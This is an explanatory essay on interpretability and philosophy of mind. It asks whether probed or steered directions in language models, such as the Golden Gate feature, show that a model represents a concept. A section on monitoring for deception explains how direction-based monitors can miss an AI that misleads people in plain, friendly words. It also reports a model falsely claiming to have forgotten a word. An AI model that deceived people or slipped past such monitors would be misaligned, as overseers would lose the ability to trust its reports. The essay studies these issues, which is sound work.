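# Whether a Steerable Linear Direction Amounts to a Model Having a Concept

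## Directions, steering and representation

A language model is a neural network that computes, piece by piece, how a text should continue. In doing so it produces many intermediate numbers, which researchers in mechanistic interpretability study to find out how the model arrives at its output. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., May 2024), a paper from Anthropic, is one of the field's best-known studies. It broke the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's mid-sized commercial model, into as many as 34 million components called features. One of these features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

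Almost all of the feature's strongest responses were to mentions of the bridge. It responded more weakly to similar bridges, other San Francisco landmarks and tourist sights. When the team fed in the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, this feature was the most active on average in each language. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the team had extracted the features from text alone.

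The team then set the feature to ten times its maximum value. When asked about its physical form, Claude 3 Sonnet normally replied that it had none. With the feature amplified, its reply began "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", according to Anthropic's summary of the research. The company let the public talk to the altered model for 24 hours. *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's notice accompanying the demonstration, gives examples of the model's responses. Its suggestion for spending ten dollars was to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and its love story was about a car eager to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

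One component responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in the input and, when amplified, filled the output with references to it. A natural conclusion is that Claude 3 Sonnet represented the bridge, or even had the concept of it. Whether this is right matters little for a bridge, but the same team also found components that seemed to correspond to honesty, secrecy and manipulation. It matters much more whether a component is about honesty or merely tends to be active when honesty is present.

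### Activations, probes and steering

Claude 3 Sonnet is a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. For each position in the text, every layer computes a list of numbers called an activation. The list has a fixed length, often in the thousands, so researchers can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a vector in this space.

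Each layer computes an update from the current activation and adds it to that activation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore expresses the activation at any layer as the sum of the text's initial encoding and the updates from every layer so far. A researcher who adds a vector at a middle layer changes the activation the same way each layer does, by adding to it.

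Researchers work with directions because most of the individual numbers in the list are hard to interpret. One neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated things. When Templeton and colleagues compared a sample of their features with every neuron in the earlier layers, 82% of the features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron.

To measure how far an activation h lies along a direction w, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

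score = w · h

A probe is a classifier, usually built on a score of this kind. The researcher collects texts labelled, for example, "true" or "false", and records the model's activations on them. A training procedure then picks the w and the threshold that best sort the activations by label, leaving the model unchanged.

A simpler way to get a direction is to average. The mean activation on examples with a property, minus the mean on examples without it, gives the difference-of-means vector v. Steering adds a multiple of such a vector to the activation while the model runs:

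h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the steering strength, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. The remaining layers then compute from h′ instead of h.

Suppose activations had only two entries. Two sentences about the bridge give (3, 6) and (5, 4), and two sentences about other things give (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so their difference is v = (3, 4). Dividing v by its length, 5, gives w = (0.6, 0.8). On w, the bridge sentences score 6.6 and 6.2, and the others score 1.6 and 1.2, so a threshold of 3.9 separates the two groups. A new sentence with activation (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, so the classifier labels it as not about the bridge. Steering with α = 1 moves its activation to (5, 5), which scores 7.0, higher than either bridge sentence. Steering with α = −1 moves it to (−1, −3), which scores −3.0.

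The score measures only an activation's position along w, so (2, 1) and (−2, 4) both score 2.0 even though they are five units apart. When α is large, steering can also move the activation to a point that no ordinary text would produce.

The Golden Gate direction came from neither a probe nor an average. Templeton and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂, … and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them:

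h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The term b is a constant, and each weight f is zero or positive. Training penalises both inaccurate rebuilding and large weights, so on average fewer than 300 weights were above zero at any one position. Researchers do not choose the features in advance, but name each one after inspecting the texts on which its weight is high. The rebuilding left up to 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations unexplained. To amplify the bridge feature, the team "clamped" its weight, holding it at a chosen value whatever the text, which shifts the activation along the feature's direction much as steering does.

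For a few features, the team also tried plain subtraction on the same handful of examples that had led them to each feature. They could not interpret any of the resulting vectors from the texts that scored highest on them, and most of the vectors failed to steer the model as expected. The team attributed this to having very few examples. Subtracting average activations can work well with more data. Barez and colleagues describe how Arditi and colleagues (2024) averaged activations over prompts that a model refuses and over matched prompts that it answers, tried the difference between the averages at various layers and positions, and kept the vector that steered best. Intervening along that vector strongly altered the model's tendency to refuse.

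### The linear representation hypothesis

Methods like these rest on the linear representation hypothesis, an assumption about how networks represent information. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished two versions of it in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The weak version holds that some or many of the features a network uses are directions in activation space, and the strong version holds that all or the vast majority are. Smith considered the weak version well supported but the strong one speculative, because finding many linear features does not show that the rest are linear.

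The evidence that language models represent features as linear directions is mixed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found directions for sentiment, grammatical gender, latitude and longitude, truthfulness and political leaning. It also lists features with other shapes. Some models represent the days of the week in a circle, and some represent the numbers they add along a spiral. These cases count against the strong version of the hypothesis, which holds that all features are linear. The weak version, which holds only that some are, is nearly impossible to refute, as Lee and colleagues complain, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the "some".

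Whether a feature looks linear can depend on how the researcher describes it. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on a small network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right 62 to 75% of the time, while accuracy reached 99% for probes of whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset.

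Even a fully specified claim of this kind is about the format of a representation, and it presupposes that the network represents some feature. What makes a direction represent anything is a separate and older question.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers of cognitive science distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, such as ink on a map, a pattern of firing in a brain, or an activation pattern or direction in a network. The content is what the vehicle is about. Some well-known interpretability papers use the word "feature" for both. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects passages from these papers in which features are sometimes parts of the network, such as curve detectors in an early layer, and sometimes things in the world that the network detects, such as the head of a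 dog. The Golden Gate feature, for example, is a direction in the activation space of Claude 3 Sonnet and is distinct from the bridge it is named after.

"Representation" also has two senses. Machine-learning researchers often use it for any intermediate activation pattern, which means that every network contains representations by definition. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend the narrower sense from philosophy, in which a representation is an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and thereby drive appropriate behaviour. Representations in this sense help explain a system's successes, and also its failures, because a representation can be wrong.

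A feature's content is hard to determine because representations can be wrong. Suppose the Golden Gate feature became strongly active on a photograph of the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon, which is also a red suspension bridge. The same activation would misrepresent the scene if the feature's content is *the Golden Gate Bridge*, but not if its content is *red suspension bridge*.

The real feature's weak responses raise the same puzzle, and Templeton and colleagues offered several explanations for them. A weak response to another San Francisco landmark might indicate low confidence that the bridge is present, which would be a small error. It might indicate that the landmark is related to the bridge, which is true. Or the autoencoder might have failed to separate neighbouring features, in which case the response would not be evidence of what the model represents.

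Directions may also not be the only way a model represents content. The philosopher Fintan Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that transformers also carry content in the distances between activations, because attention, the part of each layer that moves information between positions in the text, computes and uses those distances. If Mallory is right, failing to find an honesty direction would not show that a model doesn't represent honesty.

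### Four claims about one direction

Someone who reports an "honesty direction" may be making any of four claims:

- The label is readable. A classifier can tell from the activations, better than chance, whether a text is honest.
- The behaviour is steerable. Adding a multiple of the direction makes the output more honest, or less.
- The direction represents honesty. Honesty is its content, in the explanatory sense.
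- The model possesses the concept of honesty.

Researchers can measure readability and steerability directly. Claims about representation and possession are interpretations of those measurements, but published work often moves straight from one to the other. In its summary of the Golden Gate research, Anthropic argued that features are probably "a faithful part of how the model internally represents the world" because manipulating them changes behaviour. Barez and colleagues make the link through their definition. They define a feature as a geometric structure whose activation predicts a concept's presence or expression and is causally relevant to it, and they also use "feature" for any model representation of a concept that humans can interpret.

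A label may be readable from activations that later layers never use for anything related to it. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it, and note that probing alone cannot establish use. Steering does show causal influence, but that is not enough to show representation. A tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick, but nobody infers that the tendon represents kicking. Barez and colleagues also warn that adding a vector may affect several features at once, or produce the wanted behaviour through an unintended pathway.

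Whether representing a property amounts to having a concept depends on what "concept" means. Barez and colleagues use the word for a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, and in that sense having a concept requires little more than representing the property. Many philosophers mean more by it. A frog's visual system may represent small moving prey, but that does not mean the frog can suppose that something is prey, deny it, or work out what would follow if it were. Someone with the concept of honesty can distinguish it from accuracy and bluntness, see that a true statement may still be dishonest if the speaker means it to mislead, and understand how a thief could be honest. A direction could reliably mark honest sentences in a model that had none of these abilities.

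Whether a measurement supports a claim about representation depends on what gives a state its content, and philosophers have proposed four main kinds of answer. Informational accounts hold that a state represents what it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. Use-based accounts tie content to how the rest of the system uses the state. Teleosemantic accounts hold that a state represents what evolution or learning selected it to track or bring about. Conceptual-role accounts define a state's content by its relations to other states in inference, categorisation and action. These accounts can conflict over a single direction. If a direction correlated perfectly with honesty but no later layer used it, it would represent honesty on the simplest informational account but nothing on a use-based one.

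### Monitoring for deception

The dispute matters in practice to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend. Anthropic suggested in 2024 that its techniques might be used to monitor AI systems for dangerous behaviour such as deceiving the user. The simplest such monitor would compute the score w · h while the model writes and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Its reliability would depend on whether its direction represents deception.

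In an early case that looked encouraging, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. A transformer cannot forget text that is still in its context, but the model replied that it had. One feature active just before the reply responded to internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they clamped this feature to twice its maximum activation, the model output the word and a statement that it could not actually forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

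Another feature from the same research was active when Claude 3 Sonnet read a scam email, and clamping it made the model write one. An alarm based on this feature would go off whenever a user pasted in a suspicious message and asked whether it was genuine. A deception direction could likewise score high while the model summarises a spy novel or warns someone about fraud. Templeton and colleagues cautioned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. False alarms would at least be noticeable, but a direction that tracked the vocabulary of lying would score low while a model misled someone in plain, friendly words. People would then mistake the low score for evidence of honesty.

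## Content as information carried

A deception monitor of this kind resembles a fuel gauge. For a gauge to be about petrol, its needle only has to depend on how much is in the tank, and the gauge doesn't have to understand petrol. Informational accounts of content apply this idea to minds and hold that a state represents whatever it reliably indicates. If these accounts are right, alignment researchers can find out what a direction represents by measuring what it varies with.

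The philosopher Fred Dretske (1983) defined the idea precisely in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. A signal carries the information that something is true if, given what the receiver already knows, the signal raises the probability that it is true from less than 1 to 1. In his example, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is some petrol left only if its reading makes that certain.

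Certainty is a strict requirement, but Dretske had reasons for it. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a text is honest (probability 0.91) and the information that it is in French (0.91), but not that it is an honest text in French, since the probability of both together might be below 0.9. Information could also be lost when it is copied from one signal to another, because two steps that each meet the threshold can fall below it when combined.

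The dependence must also be lawful. A thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in but not about the room next door, even if both are at 20°C, because its reading would not change if only the other room cooled. Similarly, a direction that matches by chance the label "honest" in one small dataset carries no information about honesty.

Information in this sense exists whether or not anyone knows how to extract it, and researchers can try to measure it without first deciding whether the network thinks or understands anything.

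### From a probe's loss to bits

Few activations make anything certain, so researchers use a graded measure from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. The entropy H(Z) is the uncertainty about a label Z, in bits. A yes-or-no label that splits the examples evenly has an entropy of 1 bit. H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows the activation h. The difference is the mutual information between the two:

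I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

Nobody can calculate H(Z|h) directly for a real network, since that would take the true probability of the label at every possible activation. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains how a probe gets round this. For each activation, the probe outputs a probability for each label. Its cross-entropy loss on that example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label, which is 0 for a confident right answer, 1 for fifty-fifty and large for a confident mistake. The expected loss equals H(Z|h) plus a penalty for the gap between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so:

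loss ≥ H(Z|h), and therefore I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

If half the texts are honest and a probe's average loss on new texts is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about honesty, subject to sampling error. But a high loss does not show that the information is missing, because a better probe might find it.

Harding argues that a successful probe also rules out coincidence, since it has to work on examples outside its training data. The probe shows that the information can be decoded, but not whether the rest of the network decodes it. Harding counts information as only one of three criteria for representation, alongside use and the possibility of error.

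Dretske would not have accepted mutual information as a measure of content, because it averages over many signals and gives the amount of information without identifying it. One can average the number of bits in two messages, but one can't average the news that one's grandmother has had a stroke with the news that one's daughter is getting married. Probing has the same limitation. It measures how far h narrows down the Z that the researcher chose, but doesn't single out Z from everything else that h narrows down. There is always much else. For example, a signal that carries the information that a shape is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle.

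### How much of the work the probe does

A network computes its activations from the text, so they cannot carry more information about honesty than the text does. A powerful enough probe could predict the label from the raw text. Such a probe could even be a second language model, and its low loss would then reveal very little about the network being probed.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes probes as "craftspeople", whose results depend on more than the materials they are given. Earlier researchers had compared probes to thermometers. The paper introduces control tasks to estimate how much the probe itself contributes to the results.

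Suppose a probe has to label each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. It might succeed by memorising that "walk" is a verb, an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and relabels the text to match, so "walk" might become an adjective wherever it occurs. The network never learned these tags, so a probe that gets them right must have learned them itself. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

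selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scored 97% on the real tags and 95% on random tags would have a selectivity of only 2 points, and its accuracy would be poor evidence about the network being probed. On this task, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural-network probes of similar accuracy, which is a good reason to keep probes simple.

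Barez and colleagues still describe high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives a reason to doubt this. Its new kind of probe got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. It therefore ranked worst on selectivity among the probes compared, while another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations cannot encode random labels. But an activation usually encodes which word it belongs to, and the word determines the random tag.

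Random tags are a problem for the informational account. Researchers chose them as a clear case of something the network does not represent, yet its activations can carry as much information about them as about nouns and verbs. Dretske could reply that the link between "walk" and its random tag is an accident of the experimenter's list, but the link between "walk" and "verb" is likewise an accident of English. The relevant difference is that English usage shaped the network during training and the list did not. That is a fact about the network's history, beyond the information in its activations.

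Controls are still useful for catching shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on two open models to predict whether an activation from the model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning recovered the answer more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. Position alone cannot explain the results, because all 50 main probes beat their controls. The average margin was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

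### Horses and cows at night

Even a perfect probe with perfect controls leaves a problem that philosophers found in informational accounts decades ago. Suppose a researcher shows an image network 50 scenes with a horse, 40 with a cow by day and 10 with a cow at night. One direction is active on all the horses and all the night cows, because a cow in the dark looks rather like a horse. It is inactive on the daytime cows.

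When the direction is inactive, no scene contains a horse. It is active in 60 of the 100 scenes, and 50 of those contain a horse, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty about whether a horse is present. Averaged over all 100 scenes, the uncertainty is 0.39 bits. For the label "horse or cow at night", no uncertainty remains whether the direction is active or inactive.

| Label | Uncertainty before, H(Z) | Uncertainty after, H(Z\|h) | Information, I(Z;h) |
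|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Horse or cow at night | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

If content is whatever the direction carries most information about, the direction represents *horse or cow at night*. Dretske's definition of information gives the same label, since only the disjunction has a probability of 1 when the direction is active. But then the direction is not wrong about the night cows, because each of them is a horse or a cow at night. Anything else that activates the direction can be added to the disjunction in the same way, so the direction can never misrepresent anything. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem.

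The account does better when mistakes are less systematic. If only five of the ten night cows activated the direction, it would carry 0.76 bits about "horse" and 0.74 about "horse or cow at night", so "horse" would be the better label by a small margin. But the direction would carry even more information, 0.99 bits, about "horse or one of these five cows". Ruling out such contrived labels requires a principle about which labels are eligible, and we can't get one from correlations.

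*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between the alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen, raises this problem as an objection to interpretability research. Wentworth argues that most interpretability methods look for a vector that is active if and only if, for example, horses are involved. A network that sometimes mistakes cows for horses has no such vector, because its horse vector is also active on some cows. A researcher would conclude that this vector stood for several unrelated things, when the network had a single concept and sometimes misapplied it. Wentworth and Petersen suggest the teleosemantic approach, which is to ask what training optimised the vector to do.

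One commenter on the dialogue thought one could identify error without appealing to purpose, by checking what the network predicts once the direction is active. If it gives even odds to brown fur and to black-and-white patches, "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe the state. If it confidently predicts that a torch would reveal a horse, and the torch reveals a cow, the network was wrong. This is a good test, and researchers could run it. But it locates error in what the state leads to, while the informational account was based only on what the state correlates with, so anyone who adopts the test concedes that correlation is not enough.

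Another commenter pointed out that the mistake may be the researcher's. If an autoencoder feature for cats is also active on raccoons, the model may be confusing the two, or the autoencoder may have found a slightly wrong direction.

When a deception monitor flags a spy novel, the result can also be read in two ways. The direction may represent deception, in which case the flag is a mistake, or it may represent *deception or a story about deception*, in which case the flag is correct.

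Another reply is to choose a better label, such as "looks like a horse", which fits both the horses and the cows at night. This leads to what philosophers call the distality problem, which is to explain why the direction represents the horse and not the pattern of pixels. A horse affects an image network only through the pixels, and the direction depends more closely on them than on the horse.

In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examined whether any theory based only on probabilities and causes could solve both problems. One theory assigns a state the content that makes the state most probable. In the version with five active night cows, a horse activates the direction every time, while the broader class "horse or cow at night" does so in 55 cases out of 60, so the theory correctly ranks "horse" higher. But the pixel pattern that a horse produces also activates the direction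 every time, so the theory cannot rank the horse above the pixels and fails on distality. Another theory assigns the content that is most probable given the state. It can rank the horse above the pixels, but it always ranks a disjunction above its parts. None of their eight basic theories solved both problems, nor did any of 240 combinations or a version using mutual information. One odd formula with squared probabilities did solve both, but it failed a slightly stricter version of the disjunction problem.

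The distality problem is acute for language models because everything reaches them as text. A speaker's honesty can affect an activation only through the wording, so the activation carries at least as much information about the wording as about the honesty. A direction for honesty and a direction for honest-sounding phrases can therefore look much the same when judged by the information they carry.

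### A learning period and asymmetric dependence

Dretske's own solution was that a structure in the brain acquires the role of carrying a particular piece of information while the creature learns, and keeps that content afterwards, even when the information is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this with a teacher who trains a pupil, in good light and without distractions, to tell real dogs from foxes, stuffed dogs and the like. If a fox triggers the pupil's dog state after the lessons, the pupil has made an error.

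Fodor objected that there is no principled point at which learning stops. This objection is weaker for a trained network than for a child, because developers stop updating the network's weights on a known date. But developers usually train a commercial model in several stages with different objectives, and Harding notes that it is unclear whether adapting to examples in a prompt also counts as learning.

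Fodor's other objection is harder to answer. Had the pupil seen that fox just before the last lesson ended, it would have triggered the same state, so perhaps the pupil had learned *dog or fox* all along. A researcher can check this for a network, because developers often save copies of the weights during training. The researcher could load the last copy saved before training ended and show it a cow at night. If the direction is active, the learning period did not rule out the disjunction.

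Honesty is also a difficult case because Dretske's theory requires the state to carry its information without exception during the learning period. Language models learn from text that nobody has sorted into honest and dishonest, so there is little reason to expect a period in which a direction was active only on honest text. A researcher's labelled dataset might provide such a period, but only for the probe trained on it.

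Fodor proposed a different repair, called asymmetric dependence. A state means *horse* if it is a law that horses cause it, and if anything else that causes it does so only because horses do. If horses stopped triggering the horse state, cows seen at night would stop triggering it too, but horses could still trigger it even if those cows did not. The dependence has to hold at a single time, regardless of which link was learned first. Otherwise a dog's salivation at the sound of a bell would mean food, because the bell came to cause salivation only through its pairing with food.

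A researcher could try this on the image network by retraining it until horses no longer activate the direction, then checking whether night cows still do. The researcher would then return to the original weights, remove the response to night cows, and check whether horses still activate the direction. If the first change removed both responses and the second removed only the response to night cows, the direction would seem to mean *horse*. But the result could depend on how the network was retrained. One run might remove the response to dark four-legged outlines, which horses and night cows share, while another might teach the network to ignore manes in daylight and leave the response to night cows intact. Fodor's conditions don't specify which way of breaking the link between horses and the direction counts.

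Steering causes more trouble for Fodor's second condition. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected in 1994 that a well-placed microelectrode could trigger almost any brain state, whether or not the thing it represents could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the condition would then rarely or never hold. Adding a vector to a network's activations is much like using a microelectrode, because it raises the score on the direction whether or not any horse could. Read literally, the condition therefore fails for any direction that a researcher can steer. Fodor could exclude such interventions, but he would need a reason that did not already assume what the state means.

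Wording also poses a problem for Fodor's conditions. Suppose honesty activated a direction only through one phrase. If the phrase stopped activating the direction, honesty would too. But if people began to use the phrase insincerely, it would still activate the direction, so by Fodor's conditions the direction means the phrase. In reality, honesty would activate the direction through many phrases. There may then be no single link on which all the others depend, in which case the theory assigns the direction no meaning.

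### What a readable label licenses

Some philosophers think language models already satisfy the informational account. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) rely on Othello-GPT, a small network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves without giving it the rules or any picture of the board. Probes on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that if mental representation is a matter of carrying information, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world.

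Goldstein and Levinstein's conditional is convincing. Whether Othello-GPT satisfies its antecedent depends on the version of the information account. Dretske's requires certainty, and an error rate of 1.7% falls short of that, but other versions require only that a state raise the probability of what it represents. It is harder to show that carrying information is enough for representation. The moves completely determine the board, so a state that carries full information about the moves also carries full information about the board. Goldstein and Levinstein raise a version of this worry themselves, which is that a probe might recover the list of moves, learn the rules of Othello during its own training, and work out a board that the model never represented.

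A successful honesty probe with good controls therefore shows only that a classifier of this kind can tell apart the activations that honest and dishonest texts like those tested produce at this layer. That may be enough to build a useful monitor, as long as the texts it is used on resemble the ones in the test. When they don't, the probe's past accuracy doesn't show whether it was tracking honesty or something that usually accompanied it. Nor does that accuracy show whether the model uses the difference, so Goldstein and Levinstein turn to experiments that edit the activations and check whether the model's moves change.

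## Content as use by the rest of the model

Nanda and colleagues ran such an experiment on Othello-GPT after their linear probes had recovered the board from its activations. At each layer they added a vector that flipped one square from "yours" to "mine" or the reverse, and the network then predicted moves that fitted the altered board. In *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Yetman treats this as strong evidence that the network represents the board, because its later layers depend on the information the probes found.

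Use-based accounts of content hold that a state represents a property only if the rest of the system exploits the information the state carries about that property. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets but also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A driver navigating by the map uses only the information about streets, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. If people could use the map only to soak up spilled milk, it would not represent the streets either.

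Networks encode plenty of information that their tasks don't require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm (2020)* demonstrated this with an artificial task on strings of letters. Probes could decode one property of the strings from the activations even when that property was random noise unrelated to the right answer. Networks with smaller activations seemed less prone to this. Commercial language models have very large activations, so even if a probe can decode an honesty label from them, the rest of the model may well not use it.

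### Testing for use

Harding turns the idea of use into a series of tests. The researcher picks a layer and a position in the text. The part of the model up to that layer is the encoder, which turns the input into an activation h, and the part after it is the decoder, which turns h into an output. The researcher also picks a task, with some measure of how good an output is. The activations that the model produces across the task represent a property Z if they meet three criteria:

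- Information: the activations carry information about Z.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z.

A successful probe establishes Information. Use is harder to establish because it is a claim about what would happen if h were different. If the model uses the information about Z, then removing only that information from h should make the output worse.

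To remove the information, a researcher has to know how the decoder extracts it. Anyone with the weights can list every multiplication the decoder performs, but can't tell from the list which of them, if any, have to do with honesty. Harding therefore uses probes as a stand-in for the decoder. Each successful probe is one way the later layers could extract Z. As rules of thumb, Harding suggests keeping only linear probes, since there is some evidence that networks decode information linearly, and dropping any probe that a smaller one of the same kind can match.

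An edit to h meets what Harding calls the ablate condition if it makes every one of these probes less certain about Z. Suppose a probe gives an activation a 95% chance of coming from an honest text, which leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty. If the edit lowers that chance to 60%, the uncertainty rises to 0.97 bits. The edit has to work on all the probes because, if it worked on only one, the decoder might still extract the information in a way that probe misses. The output would then stay the same, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model did not use Z.

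It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit one property with an effect caused by damage to another. For example, a model correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". A researcher removes the information about whether each noun is singular or plural, and the preference disappears. But the edit may also have scrambled the information about which noun is the subject, and that alone could explain the result. Harding therefore adds a control condition that probes for every other property must give almost the same predictions after the edit as before. An ablate intervention is an edit that meets both conditions.

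Researchers can't train a probe for every other property, so they would control for the ones that feature in rival explanations. If the concept is honesty, these would include tone, topic and sentiment. Researchers can also compare the side effects with those of a random edit of the same size.

Even then, damage to the output shows use only if it is the damage one would expect from losing Z. Harding borrows an example from a referee, in which a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If the model loses the information about number, the split should move towards 50–50. If it switches to "was" and "were" in the same 99-to-1 proportion, the edit has changed the output, but the model still has the information that the subject is singular.

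Real experiments only approximate this. One common method trains a linear probe, deletes the part of each activation that the probe relies on, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats this until no linear probe succeeds. Harding points out that non-linear probes can sometimes still recover the property. The deletion may also remove information about other properties that share the same directions, which is bound to happen when a model encodes more properties than its activations have dimensions.

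### Correcting an error

Testing for misrepresentation requires a different edit. Suppose BERT, an early language model from Google, has to judge whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." One explanation is that it represented the noun "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, Harding would edit the activation so that the output of every plausible probe for the word's part of speech moves towards a chosen answer, while the outputs of probes for other properties stay the same. Harding calls this a modify intervention, and calls it a correct intervention when the chosen answer is the true one, here "noun". If BERT rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical after the correct intervention, the original activation misrepresented the word. If it doesn't, the explanation fails, at least for that activation.

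This lets a use-based account reply to the disjunction problem. If changing the state from "horse" to "cow" makes an image network better at naming animals in images taken at night, the original state misrepresented the cow as a horse rather than correctly representing some broader category.

Researchers often make such edits by copying in the activation from a second text that differs from the first only in the property of interest. Harding notes that this works only if the model represented the second text correctly, which is part of what the researcher wants to find out. Suitable pairs are also scarce. A researcher can easily change "he" to "she" and leave the rest of a sentence alone, but an honest answer and a dishonest one usually differ in many other ways.

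Yetman's account is similar but has no criterion for misrepresentation. Harding wants correct representations to explain success and incorrect ones to explain failure. Yetman objects that an accurate map, used upside down, will reliably get a driver lost. This shows that failure does not always come from a wrong representation, but Harding's test already allows for that, because an accurate map has nothing to correct. A map that is both wrong and used upside down is a harder case, because correcting it might not help the driver. Harding concedes that misrepresentation typically, but not always, makes performance worse.

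Harding and Yetman also disagree about whether representation is relative to a task. Harding holds that a model represents Z relative to a particular task. Yetman thinks this is too narrow, since a map of Toronto explains how someone can get between any two points in the city, not only from the railway station to the shopping centre. The difference matters for honesty because a model might use a direction only to answer true-or-false quizzes. Harding could say that this model represented truth in quizzes, while Yetman would expect a representation of truth to also help explain how the model behaves when it gives advice or reports on its own work.

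### Representations or look-up tables

Yetman's larger aim is to show that representations drive at least some of what language models do. The rival view is that a model is an enormous look-up table, which stores inputs with suitable outputs and retrieves the output that matches a given input. Such a table has no output for an input it does not contain, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12.

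Li and colleagues, by contrast, retrained Othello-GPT on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play, then tested it on games that included them. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the network trained on everything. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a GPT model 60 examples of colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. It scored 36% when they rotated the whole colour space, which gave every code a new name but preserved the relations between colours. The model could hardly have memorised these new pairs. When the codes and names were paired at random, it scored 13%.

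A defender of look-up tables could say that the table is approximate. Yetman describes a translator that has stored "kitten" with *chaton* and gives the same answer for "kitty", which is not in its table, because the two words share several pairs of letters. Yetman replies that the stored letter patterns are themselves representations. That may be right, but if matching pairs of letters is enough for representation, then showing that a model has representations is little evidence that it represents anything as abstract as honesty.

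Yetman does not think that behaviour alone can show whether a system represents something. A driver who reaches a school from an unfamiliar starting point may have a mental map, or may have a habit of turning right that happens to lead there, and only the driver's internal states can distinguish the two. Yetman sets four conditions that are together enough for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour.

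Yetman thinks that a simple probe can establish the first two of these, because if a small linear probe can learn to extract some information, a deep network can too. But the network's layers may not have learned to extract it, so the case for representation rests on experiments that intervene on the state.

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith adapts a remark of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein and says that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts on which it is most active. When Smith studied how small models handle relative clauses, several features marked whether a noun was singular or plural, although the texts that activated them most suggested something narrower. Someone who saw only those texts would have misnamed the features, at least for their role in sentences with relative clauses.

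Some features might have no suitable texts. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter does not stand for anything in the program's input or output. If a network had a state like this, one could understand it only by understanding the procedure it was part of. Smith later argued more generally that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, one can ask how the feature understands the concept, and any answer of that kind raises the same question again. Smith concluded that functions give representations their meaning, not the other way round.

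### Steering the Golden Gate feature

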